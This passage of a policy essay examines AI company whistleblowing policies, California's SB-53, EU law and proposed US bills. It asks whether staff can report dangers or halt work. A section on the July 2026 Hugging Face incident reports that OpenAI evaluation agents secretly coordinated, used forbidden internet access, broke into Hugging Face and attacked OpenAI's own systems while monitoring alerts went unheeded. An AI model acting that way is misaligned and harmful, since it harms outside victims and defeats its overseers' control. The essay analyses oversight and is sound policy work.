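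The policy also lets staff report to outside authorities, such as the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. This meets the letter's request for access to regulators, though the law probably required much of it. The letter also asked for a route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but the policy protects only reports to public authorities. That leaves out non-profits such as METR, where some of the best-informed outsiders work. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

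OpenAI has not accepted the letter's request to protect employees who disclose confidential information to the public. Its policy lists any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct, and gives leaks to the media as an example. OpenAI's announcement of the policy sounds close to the letter's third principle, which also protects trade secrets. The announcement says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, which it distinguishes from raising concerns.

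Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defines trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them, weakening the company's competitive advantage. He defines confidential information much more broadly, as anything non-public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. On these definitions, the minutes of a meeting at which managers dismissed an alarming test result would normally be confidential but not a trade secret. An employee who gave them to a newspaper would commit misconduct under OpenAI's policy, but the letter's fourth principle would protect that employee if other processes had failed.

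Employees in the European Union get something closer to what the letter wanted. In an appendix to the policy, OpenAI recognises that EU law may protect public disclosure if the employee has already reported the concern internally or to an authority and no appropriate action followed in the time the law allows, if the employee reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to the authorities risks retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin may therefore have a protection that a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco lacks. OpenAI included these exceptions because the law contains them, so they don't show that it accepted the letter's argument.

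The letter's principles covered both current and former employees, but OpenAI's main policy covers only people who currently work for the company or provide services to it. The EU appendix also covers former employees where EU law requires it. Elsewhere, former employees are still bound by confidentiality but have no protection under the policy.

### Anthropic

Anthropic also began to change its rules before the letter. In May 2024 it announced an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. That July Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had started removing the terms on 1 June and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. The first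 of June was three days before the letter but two weeks after Vox's investigation of OpenAI, so the investigation is more likely to have prompted the change.

In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that non-disparagement terms would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. This matched the letter's first principle fairly closely. The promise probably still holds, since Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the policy's third version, from February 2026, as "similar to those in our previous RSP".

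Anthropic took longer to publish its rules on reporting. In November 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a non-public whistleblowing policy and expected to share more soon. In December it published a policy on non-compliance and retaliation, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes. Employees can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the scaling policy (then Jared Kaplan), or to Anthropic's president if they are about the officer.

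AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first company to publish such a policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That seems generous, because Anthropic published its framework for complying with California's SB-53 in the same month, and that law requires large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel. AIWI had also been campaigning for publication since July. But the law doesn't explain everything, since Anthropic's anonymous line was more than a year older than SB-53.

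The policy's main limitation is that it covers breaches of the scaling policy and little else. A breach needn't be illegal, so the policy covers some lawful but dangerous conduct. But if the scaling policy permits a training run that an employee thinks is reckless, there is no breach to report. In July 2026, Anthropic listed two other channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The employee could raise the objection in the forum, but Anthropic describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. Anthropic doesn't promise that a report through any of the three will pause the work.

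### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) launched a campaign for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had already done so. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign, including lawyers, academics and former employees of AI companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies by January 2026.

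AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on how much they disclose. A company reaches the lowest level by acknowledging that it has a policy, the next by publishing the policy, and the highest by publishing results, such as how many reports it received and how many of the people who made them later left. In June 2026, the table showed that all six had reached the lowest level, only OpenAI had reached the next, and none had reached the highest. Anthropic was still marked "No" for a public policy, either because AIWI doesn't count a partial policy or because it hadn't updated the table.

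xAI has disclosed slightly more than that its policy exists. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July 2025 that its non-public policy applied only to xAI employees. Read literally, that leaves out former staff and contractors. It again reported a non-public policy when the Future of Life Institute (2025) repeated the question in November.

The available evidence on Google DeepMind concerns its parent company. AIWI cites a comparison of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked in the bottom three. It also mentions that Google settled a claim of wrongful dismissal over research misconduct after trying to have the case thrown out. Neither shows directly how DeepMind treats a researcher who objects to a model. There is even less evidence on Microsoft, which appears in neither AIWI's table nor the Future of Life Institute's survey.

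AIWI thinks companies that keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger ones than OpenAI's. This is a weak inference, since OpenAI published its policy after a scandal, and a company with a good policy but no scandal may have seen no need to publish it. But outsiders, including people deciding whether to take a job at one of these companies, can't check.

### The published policies and the four principles

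The table compares the two published policies, with Anthropic's as AIWI describes it.

| Question | OpenAI (12 January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff report a concern anonymously? | Yes | Yes, if it concerns a breach of the scaling policy |
| Can outsiders verify the anonymity? | No published audit | Internal and external reviews promised, without details |
| Does the concern reach the board? | Only if Compliance escalates it | Goes to an executive; AIWI mentions no direct route to the board |
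| Does the policy offer a route to regulators? | Yes, without notice to OpenAI | None mentioned by AIWI |
| Does it offer a route to an independent expert body? | No | None mentioned by AIWI |
| Does it cover former staff? | Only where EU law requires it | Written for employees and board members |
| Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? | Yes | Only if it breaches the scaling policy |
| Does it protect a public warning that contains confidential information? | Only in limited cases under EU law | No such protection mentioned by AIWI |
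| Does a concern suspend the work? | No | No such rule mentioned by AIWI |

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to the letter on non-disparagement, and Anthropic went further than OpenAI by promising to protect public criticism on safety grounds. OpenAI's ban on retaliation is in one way broader than the letter's first principle. It covers any adverse action against a person who raises a concern in good faith, while the principle mentions only vested economic benefits. California has since made some of this compulsory. As the Harvard law student Ben Gantt explains, SB-53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects, but it covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

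Both companies adopted part of the letter's proposal on anonymous reporting. Each has a reporting channel, but neither has shown outsiders that it is anonymous or arranged for reports to reach an independent expert body. The letter also called for a culture of open criticism, which the companies support mainly in written policies and mainly for internal discussion. OpenAI encourages "robust and good faith internal discussion", whereas the letter called for employees to be able to raise the same concerns with the public.

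Neither published policy promises not to punish people who make confidential information public as a last resort, which was the letter's most contested request. OpenAI's rules point in the opposite direction, except where European law overrides them. Companies were evidently more willing to improve channels whose recipients keep information private than to protect employees who take it to the public.

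The changes did not alter who had the authority to halt work. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had not asked for that authority, so leaving it unchanged broke no promise. But even under the better of the two policies, employees who raise a concern provide information and someone else decides what to do. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule on monitoring alerts comes closer to a right to halt work, but it followed the Hugging Face break-in two years later and has no evident connection to the letter.

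### How much protection do the policies give?

AIWI has made the most detailed outside assessment of OpenAI's policy. With help from whistleblowing scholars and an employment lawyer, it judged the 2024 version against the EU whistleblowing directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, then sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In a preliminary review, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the new policy significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how many of these changes resulted from the recommendations.

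The improvements included the separate category for AI safety concerns, the larger role for Compliance and firm deadlines for misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for AI safety concerns and promises them only "timely consideration". Even a month could be too long for an employee who wants to stop a launch planned for next week.

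AIWI also noted that the policy doesn't mention appeals or a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for employees who disagree with the outcome, though OpenAI may offer these in practice. Going by the policy alone, an employee worried about a decision by the chief executive would have to rely on Compliance, an internal team, to take the matter to the board. AIWI could not tell how independent of executives that team is. AIWI is not especially lenient towards OpenAI, and its co-founder sharply criticised the company over the October dismissals (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

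Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks from AI companies, with overall scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Their governance scores are a poor guide to how any one company treats employees who speak up, because they combine speak-up culture with decision-making, audit, board oversight and transparency. The grades are also based on safety frameworks, so they could understate the protections at a company like OpenAI, which sets them out in a separate document.

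The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six areas, by Stelling and colleagues' count, including one on whistleblowing policies. Part of its evidence comes from a questionnaire that companies fill in. They can say that they have a public policy, a private one or none, and a company that prefers not to answer skips the rest of the whistleblowing questions. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, chose not to answer in both July and November 2025. The answers show which companies say they have a policy, but a company's own description is weak evidence that the policy works.

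Evidence from employees would be better, but there is little of it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and reports that a large share didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. In an anonymous survey, one respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may be warier than their colleagues. The responses show that some insiders distrust these channels, but not how common the distrust is or whether it has fallen since 2024.

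AIWI also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers start inside the company, so most retaliation cases would involve internal reports even if those reports were no riskier than external ones. In the SEC's 2021 figures, which AIWI also cites, about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally.

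A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable. Most American technology workers are employed at will, meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly grants them and doesn't disclaim them in the employment contract. It found no such binding language in OpenAI's policy. An employee fired for raising a concern under the policy would probably have to rely on a statute to get the job back.

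## Does the law protect an employee who stops work as it protects one who reports?

A California statute protects a researcher from being fired for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general. She probably has no such protection if she is fired for stopping the training run. American law mostly protects people who stop working because their own safety is at risk, because their employer wants them to break the law, or because they and their coworkers are jointly protesting their working conditions. Even then, it protects them for stopping their own work and gives them no authority over anyone else's.

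### Reporting under California law

California's SB-53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law bans contracts that block protected reports and forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who makes one. The term covers only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who tests models for dangerous abilities presumably qualifies. An engineer who keeps the training computers running may see just as much of that risk and not qualify, and Gantt says it is unclear which staff are covered.

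The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB-53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies even if nobody has broken a rule, which partly answers the letter's complaint that whistleblower law covered only illegal conduct.

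But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Gantt points out that a report about chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes would probably not qualify.

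SB-53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect a disclosure to a newspaper or an independent body such as METR. A report to the attorney general may never become public, because the law exempts it from California's public records act. From 2027 the attorney general must publish only an anonymised annual summary.

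Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Employees need only a good-faith belief in the danger to use it, and the developer must send them monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This gives covered employees a surer route to the board than OpenAI's policy, under which Compliance decides what to escalate. But because the developer can share reports as rarely as once a quarter, directors might not read about a dangerous launch until weeks after it happened.

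SB-53 gives employees who report the most protection once a dispute reaches court. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from reporting.

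These rules matter because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB-53 might not have helped her even if she was right, since concerns about child safety seldom fit its definition of catastrophic risk.

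An employee whom SB-53 doesn't cover can rely on an older California statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees in general when they report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. SB-53 expressly preserves this right, so an engineer it doesn't cover is still protected when reporting a breach of SB-53 itself, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

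### Reporting in Europe and under the federal bill

European employees have had comparable protection for only a few months. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work and report them. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the European Commission's advance notice that this protection would extend to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that before that date, people who reported such breaches had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless another area of EU law already protected them.

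The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing the AI Act on the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office's online reporting tool is open to people with a professional connection to a model's provider, a wider group than SB-53's covered employees. They can stay anonymous, send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

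In principle, the Directive protects an employee in Europe only for reporting a breach, not a danger alone. But it also counts conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach, and the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that knew of a grave danger and ignored it would probably be in breach. Of the three measures here, only the Directive expressly protects going public, on the conditions that OpenAI's policy repeats for its European staff. Employees enforce these rights through national laws, so the details vary by country.

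The third measure, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

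The bill would cover far more people than SB-53, including all current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" when its AI poses a serious, identifiable threat to the public or to national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response, because an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. They also note that the bill leaves out many outside evaluators, who test a developer's models without being its employees or contractors.

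The bill protects reports to supervisors, regulators, the attorney general and Congress. It has no provision on public disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues say that no American law yet protects employees who disclose directly to the public. They would protect such disclosures when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This proposal is close to the letter's fourth principle.

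They also found that the bill wouldn't protect an employee who refuses an order, even if the employee reasonably believes the order is illegal. They recommend adding that protection, but it would cover only refusing an instruction, not stopping a run that colleagues were operating.

These laws concentrate on information because their purpose is transparency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, grouped whistleblower protections with outside testing and public reporting as ways to increase it. SB-53's opening findings describe them in the same way. That purpose is met once somebody with authority learns of the danger.

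### Refusing dangerous or illegal work

The best-known American protection for stopping work is a federal regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It protects an employee who has no reasonable alternative and refuses in good faith to face a dangerous condition at work. A reasonable person in the same position would have to conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury and that the authorities could not remove it in time. Where possible, the employee must first have asked the employer to fix the problem.

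The Supreme Court upheld this regulation in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Whirlpool's factory in Marion, Ohio, had a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell from a conveyor. Maintenance workers had to climb onto the screen, and in June 1974 one fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, two of his colleagues refused an order to work on it. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands.

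The Court upheld the regulation but emphasised how little power it gave the workers. They could refuse to go onto the screen, but they couldn't order Whirlpool to repair it or to clear other people from the area. Refusing was also risky, because an employer may discipline a worker whom a court later finds to have acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The stop-work authority that some employers grant is therefore much broader than the legal right to refuse.

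A dangerous AI model rarely meets the regulation's conditions. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens the researcher no more than anyone else, and the harm may be months away, which leaves time to contact the authorities. She might have a better claim if a model were controlling laboratory equipment beside her and behaving unpredictably. California's rule on refusing unsafe work covers hazards to fellow employees but not to the public.

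European law is more generous, at least on paper. A 1989 directive on workplace safety, 89/391, covers serious and imminent danger to a worker's own safety or "that of other persons". A worker who can't reach the responsible superior must be able to take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences, and may not be put at a disadvantage for doing so unless careless or negligent. An engineer who couldn't reach a manager and shut down a model in the middle of a cyberattack could argue that this wording protects them. But the directive concerns safety at work, and a court might well decide that "other persons" doesn't include strangers whom the company's software might harm.

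The more promising American argument for an AI researcher is that the work is illegal. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. SB-53 makes this protection more useful because it requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. If a published framework requires a halt at some level of danger and managers continue a training run anyway, a researcher who refuses to work on it can argue that they asked her to help break a state law.

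In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court held that an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would actually have broken the law, whereas one who reports an activity needs only reasonable cause to believe that it did. Since frameworks contain vague phrases such as "adequate safeguards", a researcher who refuses could lose even if her judgment was sensible and well informed.

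### Refusing together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists walked out of a Baltimore workshop because it was bitterly cold. The Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate them and said it didn't matter whether their decision to walk out was reasonable. So two AI researchers who stop work together don't have to prove they judged the danger correctly, as long as their protest is about something the Act covers.

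The National Labor Relations Act covers workers' interests as employees, mainly pay, hours and working conditions. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board, which applies the Act, held that the Act didn't protect the call because the nurses were concerned about their patients' welfare and not their own working conditions. Researchers who refuse to train a model because it might harm the public are in much the same position.

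The reason they give could therefore decide the case. If the same researchers walked out because the company had fired a colleague for raising a safety concern, or to demand protection for people who raise such concerns, they would be protesting how it treats its employees. The Act would probably protect them, though the company could hire permanent replacements while they were out. The Act also excludes supervisors, so a senior researcher who assigns and directs other people's work may have no protection.

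The Act mainly protects withholding one's own labour. Since *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), employers have been able to dismiss workers who occupy a plant to stop production, and a court could treat shutting down colleagues' training jobs as a similar interference with company property. Workers who simply walk out can also lose protection. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), drivers went on strike with wet concrete in their trucks, and the Court held that the Act didn't protect them because they hadn't taken reasonable precautions to avoid foreseeable damage. Researchers who leave a training run may therefore reduce their legal risk by saving a copy of the model first.

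### One researcher, two acts

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests models for biological risks. One morning she finds that a model in training gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen. She reports this to her manager and the attorney general. That afternoon, without permission, she uses her account to stop the training job. The company dismisses her two days later.

SB-53 almost certainly protects the report. She is a covered employee, both recipients are on the law's list, and her test results give her reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. If she also reported a breach of the law, she could rely on another California rule, which Gitau and colleagues cite as a model for Congress. Under that rule, punishment within 90 days of such a report is presumed to be retaliation.

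Protection for the stop is much harder to find. SB-53 covers disclosures and contains nothing on halting work. The refusal regulation doesn't help because the employee wasn't in physical danger. The National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover her because she acted alone and for the public's sake. The rule on illegal work would require her to prove that continuing the run would have broken the law. Even then, it might not protect her, because she did more than decline to take part. California also makes it a crime to knowingly disrupt computer services without permission. There is an exception for acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work, but the company might argue that it doesn't apply.

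Her remaining option is to sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim Gantt suggests for employees dismissed after disclosing a serious risk. Courts developed this claim partly for people who refused to break the law. It is unclear whether it would cover someone who shut down lawful but dangerous work, and a judge might hesitate to let each employee decide what public safety requires.

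The stop could also damage her case over the report. The company will say that it dismissed her for interrupting an expensive job and would have done so even if she had never contacted anyone. If the court believes this, the company may have the legitimate, independent reason that SB-53 allows. She could answer with evidence of how the company has treated other employees. If an engineer who cancelled a similar job by mistake got only a warning, the company will struggle to prove that it would have dismissed her for the stop alone.

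She would have been safer if she had reported the danger, refused to do any more work on the model and asked somebody with authority to stop the run, but the run would have continued in the meantime. If the company had given her authority to halt jobs in such cases, it would have lost its best argument against her, because she would have been doing her job.

### Whether a report obliges the company to pause

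The law thus gives fairly strong protection to a report that reaches an approved recipient, and very little to an employee who halts work. This would matter less if a report automatically paused the work, but none of SB-53, the Whistleblower Directive or the federal bill requires that. SB-53 requires the company to give monthly updates on a report, and in Europe the AI Office has three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases. Even after a critical safety incident, SB-53 gives the developer 15 days to notify the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and doesn't require the developer to stop using the model.

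A company's own promises can still legally require it to halt. If its framework under SB-53 says it will stop development at a certain threshold, continuing would be a violation. That duty would depend on the model's capabilities and the framework's wording, whether or not an employee had complained. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and even the maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model's availability on the European market or have it withdrawn, but it must first investigate and decide to do so.

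The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). An employee's report could then lead to a compulsory halt if the secretary found it convincing. The bill would also bring state frontier safety laws, such as California's SB-53, under federal control, according to its co-sponsor's office (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the end of November, the co-sponsor was rewriting the bill to displace only less stringent state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The effect on SB-53's whistleblower rules will depend on the final text.

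Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install a way to shut them down. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate in September, but Senator Rand Paul objected that such a broad requirement could cover search engines and medical software. The bill would leave companies responsible for using the switch, so managers could still reserve its use for themselves.

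## Can a public warning do the job of an internal halt?

American law protects employees who report a danger much better than those who stop the work, so an AI researcher might warn people and rely on them to stop it. Whether a warning is enough depends mostly on how soon the harm will come and whether anyone she warns can prevent it.

### Why a warning might be enough

An employee can warn the public without the company's authorization, but has a right to halt work only if the company grants one. The company can cancel a halt but not a public warning, although it can punish the employee who gave the warning.

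Warnings can also reach governments, which can stop work at more than one company. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two interventions from the summer of 2026. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models stopped for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. Nolan doesn't connect either decision with a warning from an employee, but an employee with evidence about a dangerous model could at least have taken it to officials with the power to intervene.

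Public warnings have the clearest advantage over internal halts when a company's leaders are the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, could probably end any halt an employee called, but an employee who warns the public bypasses him. Saunders, explaining the right-to-warn letter he had signed, wrote that its principles should let people address concerns without trusting the company to handle them by itself.

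### What a warning leaves to other people

A public warning doesn't stop the work until somebody else acts on it. A journalist has to check the story, an official has to decide that the matter is their agency's responsibility, and the agency needs the legal power to intervene. The journalist, the official or the agency may be slow or may disagree with the employee.

Outsiders may also be unable to judge the warning, because the best evidence is often confidential. Without it, they have to trust the employee, but publishing it may do harm. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company told a software supplier on 6 July 2026 about a flaw that OpenAI's models had discovered and used. If an employee had described the flaw to a newspaper that week, criminals might have learned of it before the supplier's customers could protect themselves, whereas stopping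 the models would not have revealed it.

### The Hugging Face incident by date

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of speed. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
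| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that OpenAI needn't stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds a more serious compromise and takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
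| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the evaluation down |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

A halt could have prevented the attack at several points before 11 July. The best opportunity was on 27 June, when on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation. They decided against it, so the problem that day was their judgement more than their lack of authority. A right to halt work would have helped if a more cautious colleague had seen the same alert and disagreed. OpenAI doesn't mention such a colleague in its report, although it admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

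OpenAI in effect halted its cyber evaluations on 5 July, then made repairs and restarted them two days later. The halt failed to prevent the attack, which began four days after the restart. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. A halt gives reviewers time to find the problem, but if they miss it, the danger remains when work resumes.

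A warning might also have worked in late June, since there were two weeks left before the attack. But the public couldn't have switched anything off, so a newspaper story would have had to shame OpenAI's managers into doing so. A private message to Hugging Face might have been more useful, because the company could have strengthened its defences. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this in June.

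Nobody at OpenAI could have halted the work or warned the public during the attack, because nobody there knew it was happening. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of it roughly a week later. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that estimate is right, somebody would have had ample time to stop the evaluation, but very little time to persuade a reporter, an editor and then a regulator that it needed to be stopped.

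The only public warning in these weeks came from the victim, Hugging Face. By 16 July it had contained the attack on its own systems and reported it to the police. OpenAI read the announcement and contacted the company the next day as another possible victim. OpenAI's evaluations kept running, and on 19 July agents were breaking into parts of its own infrastructure. Staff intervened in response to an internal alert, about five and a half hours after it sounded.

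Hugging Face's announcement helped establish who was responsible. When OpenAI's staff found stolen credentials on 20 July, they contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. Without the announcement, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover how much damage its agents had done elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the companies were in contact.

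In its August report, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. It evidently did not do so in time to prevent the confusion over September's training run.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Most disputes about AI safety develop more slowly, so a warning has a better chance of working. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. The signatories feared that once AI systems automate AI research, AI abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them.

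The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, thezvi thought this distinction explained much of the letter's support, because people could sign it without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

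Many outsiders missed the distinction. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation, made the same mistake. If readers can misunderstand a short public letter with no technical detail, they could easily misunderstand a warning about the results of a particular test.

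The letter was also an unusual warning because some of the signatories ran the companies. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Amodei didn't need a halt right, since he could already order Anthropic to stop. Such people might hold back because, according to the letter, each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In a tally that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, based on LinkedIn's workforce figures. The letter is therefore good evidence of worry among senior people, but weaker evidence of what most employees thought.

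OpenAI's pause in August is hard to credit to the letter, because the company gave other reasons for it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Congress had also started to act before the letter appeared. According to the Stanford Review, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the attack, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended FRONTIER Act the same day. The letter came out five days later, so it can't have caused either bill, though it may have helped them gain support. The Review argues that a network of campaigners used the attack, the letter and a later resignation to promote a slowdown. If so, the letter's own effect is even harder to isolate, but that wouldn't mean the signatories were insincere or their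 fears unfounded.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves to develop such systems.

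His proposals received less attention than his fears. Yeniçağ published his posts in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He hoped that American developers would agree to control their pace, and said that preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also encouraged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

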